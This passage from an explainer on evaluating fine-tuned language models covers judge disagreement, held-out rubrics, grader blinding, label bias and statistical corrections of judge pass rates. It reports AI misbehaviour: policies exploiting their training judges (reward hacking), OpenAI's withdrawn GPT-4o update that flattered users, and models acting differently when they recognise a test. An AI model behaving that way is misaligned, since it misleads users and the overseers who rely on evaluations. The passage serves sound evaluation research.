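| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

Both judges found that training made the medical answers worse and the writing better. They reached opposite conclusions on science, and a team using only one judge would have been confident in whichever conclusion it got. Rubric-free grading therefore needs judges from at least two model families, and other evidence when they disagree this much.

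The decline was also smaller on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5 per cent of the weight. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the trained model's HealthBench score rose from 21.2 to 30.8 per cent while its rubric-free overall rating fell by 0.24 points. The panel preferred the starting model on 57 per cent of prompts, excluding ties.

Human grading could settle much of this, but the study has none for overall quality. Its experts checked only verdicts on single criteria, which shows that the panel can apply a rubric, but not that its overall preferences are sound. Clinicians who compared whole answers could check the facts and judge whether the extra material would help or hinder a patient. They should not be given the five dimensions, or they would apply the same standard as the model judges.

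Such a check needs few pairs when the preference is strong. If clinicians preferred the starting model as often as the panel did, 50 pairs would give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 67 to 90 per cent, well above 50 per cent. Confirming a preference as weak as the one on HealthBench would take several hundred pairs.

### A second rubric kept out of training

Another way to find omissions is to grade the answers with a second, held-out rubric. The people who write it should work from the prompts and the assistant's purpose without seeing the training rubric, because if they see it they are likely to leave out the same things. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used physicians' criteria for this purpose.

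Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation*, evaluated a LinkedIn model with a rubric partly separate from the one used in training. The model reads a member's profile and writes a short job-search query, which should keep the person's role and level but omit details such as the current employer. During training, Qwen3-8B scored queries on five dimensions. For evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B used those five and a sixth, which penalises queries that are too general and refusals to name a role when the profile clearly gives one. The test profiles came from countries not used in training.

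The best policy's score rose by 0.265 with the training judge and its rubric, on a scale from −1 to 1, but by 0.111 with the held-out judge and rubric. Liu and colleagues conclude that the training judge inflated the gain 2.4 times. Part of that ratio arises because the held-out score started higher, at 0.595 compared with 0.282, and so had less room to rise. As a share of the distance to the maximum, the gains were 37 per cent with the training judge and 27 per cent with the held-out judge, a ratio of about 1.3.

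A second policy, trained without one of the checks used for the best policy, provides clearer evidence. The check was a simple program that gave the lowest reward to any query copying six consecutive words, or a date range, from the profile. Without it, the training judge's score still rose by 0.092, but the held-out score fell by 0.036. The fall is just beyond the 0.03 that Liu and colleagues treat as a tie, but a difference in headroom could explain only a smaller gain, not a fall.

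The evaluation changed the judge and the rubric together, so it does not show which of them exposed the problem. Liu and colleagues say that the Llama judge gave a similar picture with the training rubric alone, though they do not publish those scores. If so, the sixth dimension added little. A team can separate the two causes by having both judges grade the same answers with both rubrics:

| | Training rubric | Held-out rubric |
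|---|---|---|
| Training judge | Score that training raises | Isolates the effect of the rubric |
| Held-out judge | Isolates the effect of the judge | Strictest check |

A score that drops mainly from left to right means the training rubric has left something out, while one that drops mainly from top to bottom means the policy has learned to exploit the training judge. Getting four scores takes little more work than getting two, because the answers and both rubrics already exist. One reason to write the second rubric from scratch is that a rubric that repeats five of the training dimensions can still miss whatever those five and the sixth all leave out.

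### Keeping the policy's writing away from the judge

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) used rubric-free judges in a setting where the policy has little chance to influence them. At the investment company Vanguard, the researchers trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. The reward combined the rubric score with a retrieval score, which measured whether the search found passages containing the answer.

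In the test, a fixed search system ran the policy's query, and a fixed language model wrote an answer from the passages found. Two judge models not used in training, one from the OpenCompass project and the other Mistral-7B, rated this answer from 1 to 10. They were given the question and a reference answer but no rubric. Because the policy wrote only the query, any habit it had of flattering or adding a tidy summary was unlikely to carry over into the answer.

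| Reward used in training | Answer quality (0 to 1) | Answer found in top three passages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original question) | – | 71.91 |
| Retrieval score only | 0.7432 | 71.94 |
| Retrieval score and expert rubric | up to 0.7554 | up to 74.00 |

Both judges rated every policy trained with the rubric above the one trained without it. The gain is slight, about an eighth of a point on the ten-point scale. The retrieval figures, which need no judge, also rose by 2 points. With 9,000 test questions, the choice of questions would not normally produce a rise that large, but the result comes from single training runs.

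Retrieval was also part of the reward, so the last column is not strictly held out. But the search results improved even though adding the rubric reduced the weight on retrieval, so harder optimisation of the retrieval score cannot explain the gain.

### Measures that need no judge

Retrieval success is an outcome measure that a program can calculate without judging quality. Simpler measures can expose some rubric failures immediately. Before Liu and colleagues wrote their five-dimension rubric, they trained a policy on a simpler one that did not penalise copying. That policy's queries averaged 106 characters, compared with 14 to 18 for the other policies, because it pasted in text from the profile. A plot of query length would have been enough to show that something was wrong. For the medical assistant, a team could track answer length, repeated passages, and the number of characters before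 the advice to seek urgent care.

Exams with fixed answers are another option. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the four-billion-parameter policy trained on medical rubrics gained 5.8 points on HealthBench but lost 2.6 on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam. The eight-billion-parameter policy lost only 0.2 points on MedQA, although its score on the physicians' criteria was also poor. An exam can detect lost knowledge but not answers that make the right advice hard to find.

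Outcome measures lose their value as a check once they become the reward. Bansal and colleagues trained one policy to rewrite questions, rewarding it only for bringing the answer into the top ten search results. When they counted only the top three, it succeeded on 68.98 per cent of questions, which was worse than searching with the original questions. Policies also trained with the expert rubric lost at most 0.42 points when the cutoff changed from ten to three.

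### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version had passed such checks but was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes its answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much weight on short-term feedback. The company completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later.

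According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added another reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, though each had looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed test sets, generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model without a fixed script, said that the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy, which nobody had asked them to look for. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' doubts, and later called this the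 wrong decision.

None of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and the company's researchers were studying related problems, but that work was not part of the release process. The offline tests could therefore all be accurate and still miss sycophancy.

The user test had a different weakness. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model that had learned to earn approval would therefore be expected to do well, even with new users and conversations. This also limits what human grading can add to a rubric check, because people who rate an answer moments after reading it can overlook the same faults that the reward fails to penalize, especially when the answer flatters them.

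OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to expert testers. It also committed to blocking a release based on qualitative evidence of problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests cover a fault OpenAI now knows about, while the other changes give testers a way to stop a release over a fault that nobody has yet written a test for.

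## Blinding the graders

A team that has held out its prompts, criteria and judge still has to decide what the grader may know. Blinding prevents graders from marking an answer up out of loyalty to a colleague's model or down out of distrust of machines. The earlier formula for a judge's score needs one more term to show this:

$$J = q(y) + B(y) + L(\hat{s}) + \epsilon.$$

Quality $q$, bias $B$ and noise $\epsilon$ are as before. The new term, $L(\hat{s})$, is whatever the grader adds or subtracts because he or she believes that the source $\hat{s}$ wrote answer $y$. With the noise averaged out, a trained model (1) and its starting model (0) differ in score by

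$$(q_1 - q_0) + (B_1 - B_0) + (L_1 - L_0).$$

Perfect blinding makes the last bracket zero, because the grader's belief no longer depends on the real source. It does not change the second bracket. If the trained model opens every answer with a tidy summary and the grader likes tidy summaries, the grader will reward them even without knowing which model wrote them.

Blinding and a separate judge address different problems, so neither can replace the other. During reward training, the judge compares answers that all come from one policy, so model names can't bias the comparison, but policies still learn to exploit the judge. A grader that took no part in training can still be influenced by a label.

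### The procedure

Suppose a team wants physicians to compare the medical assistant before and after fine-tuning on 200 held-out prompts. A coordinator who does not grade can run the comparison like this:

1. Replace file names with random codes, delete document properties and time stamps, and take out any sentence in which a model names itself.
2. Standardise the formatting that nobody is grading, such as fonts and stock opening phrases.
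3. Shuffle the answers separately for each prompt and each grader.
4. Include answers written by physicians as well as those of the starting model.
5. Keep the key, which links codes to sources, away from everyone who grades.
6. Write down the analysis before anyone opens the key.
7. Once the grades are final, ask the graders to guess the source of each answer and give their reasons.

Anonymising a paper takes more than deleting the author line. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, prepared research papers for anonymous review by models. He also cut the acknowledgements and reference lists, because thanks to an institution or frequent self-citation can identify the authors, and he cropped page headers that showed where a paper had appeared. However, a reviewer cannot check the citations without the reference list.

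Standardising the format is harder to get right. Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of their judges, rewrite research proposals in a uniform style before grading. Such a rewrite can correct a mistake or introduce one. It would also hide some of the faults that matter most in a fine-tuned model. The 10,900-character reply about a baby's fever failed partly because it buried the referral to a doctor, and a rewrite would have fixed that. When clarity, length or organisation is part of the grade, the coordinator should leave it unchanged and accept weaker blinding. Grading a sample of answers in both original and rewritten form shows how much of a model's lead comes from presentation.

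The additional sources in step 4 make guessing harder. If graders know there are only two sources, recognising the source of one answer in a pair reveals the source of the other. Grading the starting model again also provides a fair baseline, because graders may have become stricter since they last saw it.

When the grader is a model, a script can keep the key that links each answer to its source. The script should leave the source out of each grading call and start a new conversation for each one. Otherwise, a model that drafted an answer earlier in the same conversation would grade text marked as its own.

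Fixing the analysis in advance matters because analysing the grades involves many choices, such as how to count ties and which careless graders to exclude. If a team tried five independent analyses, each with a 5 per cent chance of showing a spurious improvement, at least one would show it 23 per cent of the time. Analyses of the same grades overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5 per cent.

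### Blinded and unblinded assessors in medicine

In some clinical trials, assessors who knew which treatment each patient had received judged the same patients as assessors who did not. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012), in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, collected 21 such trials with 4,391 patients. The outcomes were yes-or-no judgements, mostly subjective, such as whether a wound had healed.

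An odds ratio divides the odds of failure in the treated group by the odds in the control group, so a lower value favours the treatment. On average, the unblinded assessors' odds ratio was 0.64 times the blinded assessors', with a 95 per cent interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Over all the trials, blinded assessors recorded 649 failures among treated patients and 686 among controls, while unblinded assessors recorded 421 and 563. The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards both groups, especially the patients who had received the new treatment.

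In the median trial, reclassifying only 2.5 patients, or 3 per cent of those assessed, would have removed the bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on 78 per cent of patients in the median trial with data on agreement, but their disagreements tended to favour the new treatment instead of cancelling out. A high rate of agreement between graders therefore does not prove that they are unbiased.

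Later reviews found smaller effects. Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence of Observer Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, extended the analysis to 66 trials and 9,451 patients and found a ratio of 0.71. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled three studies of this design, covering 83 trials, and found a ratio of 0.86.

To apply these ratios to a model evaluation, suppose the old and new versions of the assistant both fail half of their criteria. A grader who favours the new version as much as the unblinded assessors favoured new treatments would record a 50 per cent failure rate for the old version and a lower rate for the new one.

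| Trials in the review | Ratio of odds ratios | Failure rate recorded for the new version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.64 | 39 |
| 66 | 0.71 | 42 |
| 83 | 0.86 | 46 |

Even the smallest of these ratios would give a useless round of fine-tuning an apparent gain of 4 points.

Comparisons between different trials are less consistent. Pitre and colleagues pooled 12 studies comparing trials with and without blinded assessors and found a ratio of 0.82. The only analysis that adjusted for other differences between the trials gave 1.04, which shows no sign of bias. Blinded trials may be better run in other ways, so trials in which both kinds of assessor saw the same patients are better evidence. Pitre and colleagues have moderate confidence in the result from those trials and describe the overall effect of blinding as modest.

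The ratio also varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4 across the 21 trials. In some trials, the unblinded assessors were harder on the new treatment, perhaps because they were trying to be fair. A team that graded without blinding therefore cannot correct its results by subtracting a standard amount. The review *Blinding in Clinical Trials* also warns that no analytical technique reliably corrects such bias.

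Hróbjartsson and colleagues found a stronger average bias for clearly subjective outcomes (0.55) than for moderately subjective ones (0.93), though the difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, blinding matters more for grading overall quality than for judging whether an answer states the correct dose.

### True and reversed labels

An experiment can also measure the effect of a label by changing the label and keeping the text the same. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) did this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. Haverals and Martin chose 30 of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite a plain version of the story in the same styles, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect. Graders saw the translated exercise and GPT-4's version together and picked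 the one that better matched the style.

The graders were 556 people and 13 language models. One group of people saw no labels, and their instructions didn't mention AI. A second group saw the true labels, and a third saw them reversed, so that GPT-4's text carried Queneau's name. The models graded under the same three conditions, and all graders saw the two versions in random order.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's version (%) | Models choosing GPT-4's version (%) |
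|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 49.4 |
| True | 47.8 | 29.8 |
| Reversed | 61.5 | 64.1 |

Labeling the texts by source changed the preferences of both people and models. People had a slight but statistically significant preference for GPT-4's versions when they did not know the source, and none when they did. Reversing the labels changed the share choosing GPT-4 by 13.7 percentage points among people and 34.3 among models. The models had no preference without labels but chose the human text seven times out of ten when the labels were true.

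Queneau's fame could explain part of this, so Haverals and Martin repeated the test on the models with different labels. The bias was similar when the labels were "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when the texts were attributed to an award-winning AI and an unnamed human. In a larger experiment, 14 models wrote versions of the exercises and judged one another's, and the shift was 25.8 points.

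Asking graders to justify their choices doesn't guard against the bias. Haverals and Martin found that graders praised a feature under one label and criticised the same feature under the other, so each justification can look reasonable on its own.

Literary style is an extreme case, since many readers think authorship is part of what makes a text good. The labels also distinguished people from machines. A general prejudice against AI, like a judge's preference for its own model family, cancels out when two checkpoints of one policy are compared. It doesn't cancel out when the test includes answers by physicians, so the blinding has to work in that case.

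### Why some labels have little effect

In the experiment with sets of story ingredients, Chae and colleagues also collected ratings without labels. Compared with these, six of the ten models rated a set higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings of sets labelled as their own, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings of sets labelled as another model's. On average, ratings under the two labels differed by 0.43 points, or 7 per cent of the seven-point scale's range.

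The effect was weaker on the rewritten research proposals, at 0.20 points on a scale from 1 to 10, or 2 per cent of the range. It was reversed for one quality, feasibility, which the models rated slightly lower when the label called a proposal their own. A label can therefore change which strengths a grader recognises as well as the overall mark.

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test and found mostly small effects. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as lockdowns and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions: with no source, with one of five labels naming an AI, or with one of four labels describing a person. This produced 192,000 ratings. Without a source, average agreement was above 90 per cent, and labels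 naming a model usually changed it only slightly. Three of the four models agreed slightly less with statements labelled as their own, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found.

The exception was the label "a person from China", which lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics, where Grok 2's fell by 14. In one case, DeepSeek put its agreement with a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the statement came from "a person" and at 0 when it came from "a person from China". Its written reasoning was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle, so it was assessing whether the argument suited its author rather than whether it was sound.

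These ratings measure agreement with opinions, not the quality of answers, and scores above 90 per cent can't rise much further. But they show that an average over all topics can hide a large effect on one of them. A medical team might find that a label has no overall effect on grades even though it changes the grades for, say, questions about traditional remedies.

Alharbi found that author identity had no effect on the scores language models gave papers. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed 165 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with the authors' identities removed, with the papers attributed to highly ranked universities, or with the papers attributed to invented institutions with modest names. Qwen's average scores out of 10 were 7.43, 7.44 and 7.38 respectively, and Pixtral's were 7.11, 7.13 and 7.08. The labels also did not significantly change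 how many planted errors the models caught.

The two models hardly reacted to quality, which is one reason for caution. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, while both models, reading the text alone, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. A grader that gives almost everything the same mark is likely to show little effect from any change. But Qwen's scores rose by 0.5 to 0.9 points when it could also see the figures, so its scores could change. The result is reasonable evidence that a university's name had little influence on these two models. It is weaker evidence about labels such as "your own answer" or "written by an AI", which the experiments with larger effects used.

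Nobody can know in advance which label will affect which judge's grades. When the grader is a model, this is not much of a problem, because leaving out the name has no downside.

### When the text gives its author away

A grader may recognise which model produced an output, even without a label. In their main experiment, Chae and colleagues removed writing style by having each model pick 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. A simple program still correctly identified which of the ten models had made a selection 50.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent by chance. For each of the 300 selections, it found the five most similar ones and chose the model that had made most of them.

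So uniform wording does not make an answer anonymous, because the choice of content also helps identify the model that wrote it. But graders do not necessarily use the clues that a program can detect. When the same ten models graded the selections without labels, they appeared to favor their own. That preference largely disappeared after Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the selections and for two judges that barely distinguished between selections. People can miss such clues too. Haverals and Martin cite an experiment in which readers could not tell AI-generated poems from those of acclaimed poets.

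Graders are likely to recognise fine-tuned policies more easily than ordinary models, especially after too much training, so blinding is weakest for the policies that have changed most. For example, the medical policy that Mahmoud and colleagues trained gives answers nearly three times as long as the starting model's, which a physician grading them would soon notice.

Partial recognition lets part of the label's effect back in. Suppose graders have no labels but guess the source of each text, are right 75 per cent of the time, and act on each guess as if it were printed on the page. In the experiment with Queneau's exercises, true labels lowered people's preference for GPT-4 by 7.5 points and reversed labels raised it by 6.2. The remaining bias would be

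$$0.75 \times (-7.5) + 0.25 \times 6.2 \approx -4.1 \text{ points},$$

a little over half of what true labels caused.

The graders' guesses at the end of the procedure provide a check for this. With 200 pairs and two possible sources, graders who can't tell the sources apart will nearly always be right between 43 and 57 per cent of the time. A higher rate is harder to interpret, because graders who expect fine-tuning to help will guess that the better answer came from the trained model, and if the training worked, they will often be right for that reason alone. The graders' explanations help to show whether they were judging quality ("It got the dose right") or had recognised a habit of the model ("it always starts with a summary").

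A coordinator can make recognition less likely by spreading the answers over more graders, so that nobody sees enough from one source to learn its habits. A model grader cannot learn these habits from earlier answers if it starts a new conversation for each one, but it may still recognize a well-known model's style from its own training.

### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a large example of blinded grading by experts. Professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, turned their own work into 1,320 tasks. Each task has a request and a finished piece of work, such as a slide deck or a spreadsheet, and a task took an expert about seven hours. OpenAI released the requests and reference files of 220 tasks.

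For these 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which could be the human professional's. They ranked the pieces and gave written reasons. Each of seven models did every task three times, and three graders assessed each attempt, which gives 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model took roughly 2,000 hours if the experts made each comparison separately.

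The best of the seven, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. OpenAI ran the test and its own GPT-5 scored lower, so the result shows no obvious favouritism towards the company.

The blinding was incomplete, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. They removed model names from the file names but did not change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. Technical faults could also have been clues. Before the researchers improved its instructions, GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of the PDF files it made, and an expert who had seen a few could have recognised the next one.

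Converting everything to plain text would have hidden most of these signs, but it would also have changed what the experts were grading, because a client cares how a slide deck looks. It might even have changed the winner, since Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations, and GPT-5 on plain text. Removing Grok's references to itself would not have had these drawbacks.

The comparison with human work is the most vulnerable to leaks of this kind. The human professional's work won outright in 52.4 per cent of comparisons with Claude. If experts could tell which work came from a machine and favoured people as strongly as the readers of Queneau's exercises did, that bias alone could explain why the share is above one half. Some experts, such as those impressed by AI, could also have favoured Claude. Asking each expert to guess the source after ranking the work would at least show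 how often they recognised it.

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader to imitate the experts. It agreed with them on 66 per cent of comparisons, while experts agreed with one another on 71 per cent. Chance accounts for much of both figures. If graders always chose between two equally successful options, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and the kappas would be 0.32 and 0.42, so the automated grader would fall about a quarter short of the experts' agreement beyond chance. OpenAI still recommends human experts and does not treat the automated grader as a full substitute.

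### When the model can recognise the test

Even when the assessors in a medical trial are blinded, the patients may know which treatment they are getting. They may then expect more of it or follow the instructions differently. *Blinding in Clinical Trials* reports that patient-reported outcomes were exaggerated by 0.56 standard deviations when patients were not blinded. Similarly, if something in the prompt reveals that it is a test, a language model may answer more carefully or more cautiously than it would for a real user. Even if blinded graders mark those answers accurately, the marks will not reflect how the model answers real users.

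This can happen without any intent to deceive. During fine-tuning, a model sees thousands of prompts of the kind people write for rubrics, and it may learn habits that only such prompts trigger. Test prompts are often easy to distinguish from ordinary requests. GDPval tasks, for example, state everything the model needs and require one finished reply, whereas people at work often have to find out first what the task is.

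A team can test whether a model's gain depends on the style of the prompt by writing each prompt in two versions, one in the style of a benchmark and one in the words of a real user. Both versions must contain the same information, because models do worse with less context, as Patwardhan and colleagues found when they shortened their prompts. The trained model and the starting model then answer both versions, and blinded graders score all the answers. Suppose the trained model scores 70 on the benchmark versions and 60 on the others, while the starting model scores 50 and 47. The trained model drops 10 points when the prompts are reworded and the starting model drops 3, so 7 points of the trained model's apparent gain of 20 depend on the style of the prompt.

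A difference of zero would be weaker evidence, because the team tested only the clues it thought to change. Prompts from real use, with the users' consent and without their personal details, avoid many of the clues in invented prompts.

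## Estimating the true gain from imperfect grades

Every judge makes mistakes, even one kept out of training, and these mistakes affect the reported pass rate. A team can correct the rate without having people grade every answer. People grade a few hundred answers that the judge has also graded, called the calibration set, and the team compares the two sets of grades to estimate how often the judge is wrong. The team then uses this estimate to adjust the judge's pass rate on the thousands of answers that no person has graded.

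### Correcting a pass rate

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a judge that gives pass-or-fail verdicts. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of truly met criteria that it marks as met. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of truly unmet criteria that it marks as not met, so $1-q_0$ is its rate of false passes. If a model's answers truly meet a share $\theta$ of the criteria, the judge's expected pass rate is

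$$p = \theta\, q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving this equation for $\theta$, as Rogan and Gladen did for medical screening tests in 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The denominator is Youden's index, $J$. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Because the correction divides by $J$, a weak judge magnifies any error in the other numbers.

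The 95 per cent confidence interval is approximately

$$\hat\theta \pm \frac{1.96}{J}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\hat\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \hat\theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}},$$

where $n$ is the number of verdicts from the judge alone, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of unmet and met criteria in the calibration set. (For small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count and shift the centre slightly.) More verdicts from the judge shrink only the first term under the root. Beyond a certain point, only more human grades can narrow the interval.

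### Why the tuned model needs its own calibration

Suppose the medical assistant truly meets 50 per cent of its criteria both before and after fine-tuning. The judge's sensitivity is 0.95 for both models, but its specificity falls from 0.90 on the base model's answers to 0.80 on the tuned model's, because the tuned model has learned to write answers that the judge wrongly passes. The measured pass rate is therefore 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 52.5 per cent for the base model and 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 57.5 per cent for the tuned one.

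If people have graded only the base model's answers, the team knows the grading error rates only for that model. Correcting both models' scores with those rates gives (0.525 − 0.10)/0.85 = 50 per cent for the base model and (0.575 − 0.10)/0.85 = 55.9 per cent for the tuned model. Correcting the tuned model's score with the error rates for its own answers gives (0.575 − 0.20)/0.75 = 50 per cent.

| | Base model (%) | Tuned model (%) | Gain (points) |
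|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | 52.5 | 57.5 | 5.0 |
| Both corrected with the base model's error rates | 50.0 | 55.9 | 5.9 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 |

The wrong correction makes the false gain larger, because it divides the 5 points of extra false passes by 0.85. A team therefore needs people to grade the tuned model's own answers, and to do so again after any further training.

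Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, measured this effect on 35 coding agents that used the same simple software but mostly different language models. Three judges decided whether each agent had solved each of 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, and Li compared their verdicts with the benchmark's tests. Across 20 pairs of older and newer versions, the difference estimated from the judges' raw verdicts was off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the verdicts with the older version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. The judges were also weak, with median false-pass rates between 40 and 66 per cent, so the correction divided by a small $J$.

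The judges passed more solutions that had failed the tests when they came from stronger agents than when they came from weaker ones on the same problems. Presumably nobody had trained the agents against these judges, so a judge's error rates can change between model versions even without reward hacking. Part of the pattern may come from the tests, since OpenAI found that some of them reject correct solutions. Stronger agents probably write more of these wrongly rejected solutions. Independent human reviewers had yet to check the solutions.

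Using the same judge error rates to correct two models' scores can reverse their comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was truly 4.8 points better, but it was 12.7 points behind in the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models with one set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave a difference near zero, but the interval was more than 100 points wide because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($J = 0.09$).

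Lee and colleagues state that reusing error rates assumes the judge treats equally good answers alike in both datasets. They concede that this assumption can fail if length or style influences the judge, and training against a judge often changes both length and style. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends calibrating every pair of model and judge separately, after finding that judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own family.

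### Prediction-powered inference

A second method doesn't estimate sensitivity and specificity at all. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures how far the judge's average is from the human average on the same answers, and subtracts the difference:

1. Draw a random sample of the tuned model's answers, and have both people and the judge grade them.
2. Subtract the human pass rate in this sample from the judge's. The result is the judge's average overstatement.
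3. Have the judge alone grade the remaining answers.
4. Subtract the overstatement from the judge's pass rate on these remaining answers.

With human verdicts $z_j$ and judge verdicts $\hat z_j$ on $m$ sampled criteria, and the judge's pass rate $\hat p$ on the rest,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat z_j - z_j).$$

In the example, the judge might pass 115 of 200 sampled criteria (57.5 per cent), while people pass 100. The judge then overstates the pass rate by 7.5 points, and subtracting this from 57.5 gives a corrected rate of 50 per cent.

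A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate in the sample, $\bar z$, and uses the judge only to adjust for the sample being unusually easy or hard:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar z + \lambda\,(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{sample}}).$$

Suppose people pass 52 per cent of the sampled criteria, and the judge passes 60 per cent of those same criteria but 57.5 per cent of the rest, so the sample was apparently a little easy. With $\lambda = 1$, which is ordinary PPI, the estimate falls by 2.5 points to 49.5. The $\lambda$ that minimises the random error here is about 0.74, which gives 50.2. If the judge is useless, the best $\lambda$ is zero and the estimate is the human average.

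The next table applies the variance formulas to the tuned model in the example, with 200 randomly chosen human verdicts and 5,000 further verdicts from the judge. It assumes all verdicts are independent.

| Method | Expected estimate (%) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | 57.5 | ±1.4 |
| Human verdicts alone | 50 | ±6.9 |
| Correction with $q_0$ and $q_1$ | 50 | ±6.2 |
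| PPI | 50 | ±5.0 |
| PPI++ | 50 | ±4.6 |

The raw verdicts have by far the narrowest interval, and it excludes the truth.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that this ranking of the three corrections holds in large samples for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also tested the methods with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges, using Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models (414 to 494 votes per pair). They treated a random tenth of the votes as known and estimated the win rate from these and the judge's verdicts. They repeated this 1,000 times and counted how often a 90 per cent interval contained the true rate.

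| Method | Intervals containing the true rate | Average width (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | From nearly all to none | – |
| Correction with $q_0$ and $q_1$ | 100% | 76–96 |
| PPI | Slightly over 90% | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | About 90% | 27–30 |

In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the raw intervals never contained the true value. In another, they nearly always did, because the judge's errors happened to cancel at that win rate. A team with only the judge's verdicts cannot tell which case it is in.

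PPI++ did best, but its intervals are still wide. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 known votes alone would give intervals 24 to 26 points wide, so the judges seem to have added no precision. Lee and colleagues, using their own correction, similarly found that none of seven judges on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to improve on a direct estimate from the same human labels. Even when the true rate is 50 per cent, the easiest case, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85 per cent on both to do so. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

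The older correction has the advantage of staying accurate when the calibration set contains a larger share of bad answers than the test set, for example because the team picked difficult cases, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. PPI needs a random sample, so PPI++ is the better choice when a team can draw one from the tuned model's answers. But in Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead while estimating its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

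### What calibration leaves unrepaired

Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge configurations with the ratings of workers experienced in the relevant occupation. The workers had rated AI answers to workplace tasks from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant usable without edits. On the test set of 4,501 ratings, the workers found 61.1 per cent of the answers acceptable. The judges' figures ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent, although most judges ranked answers in the workers' order more often than chance.

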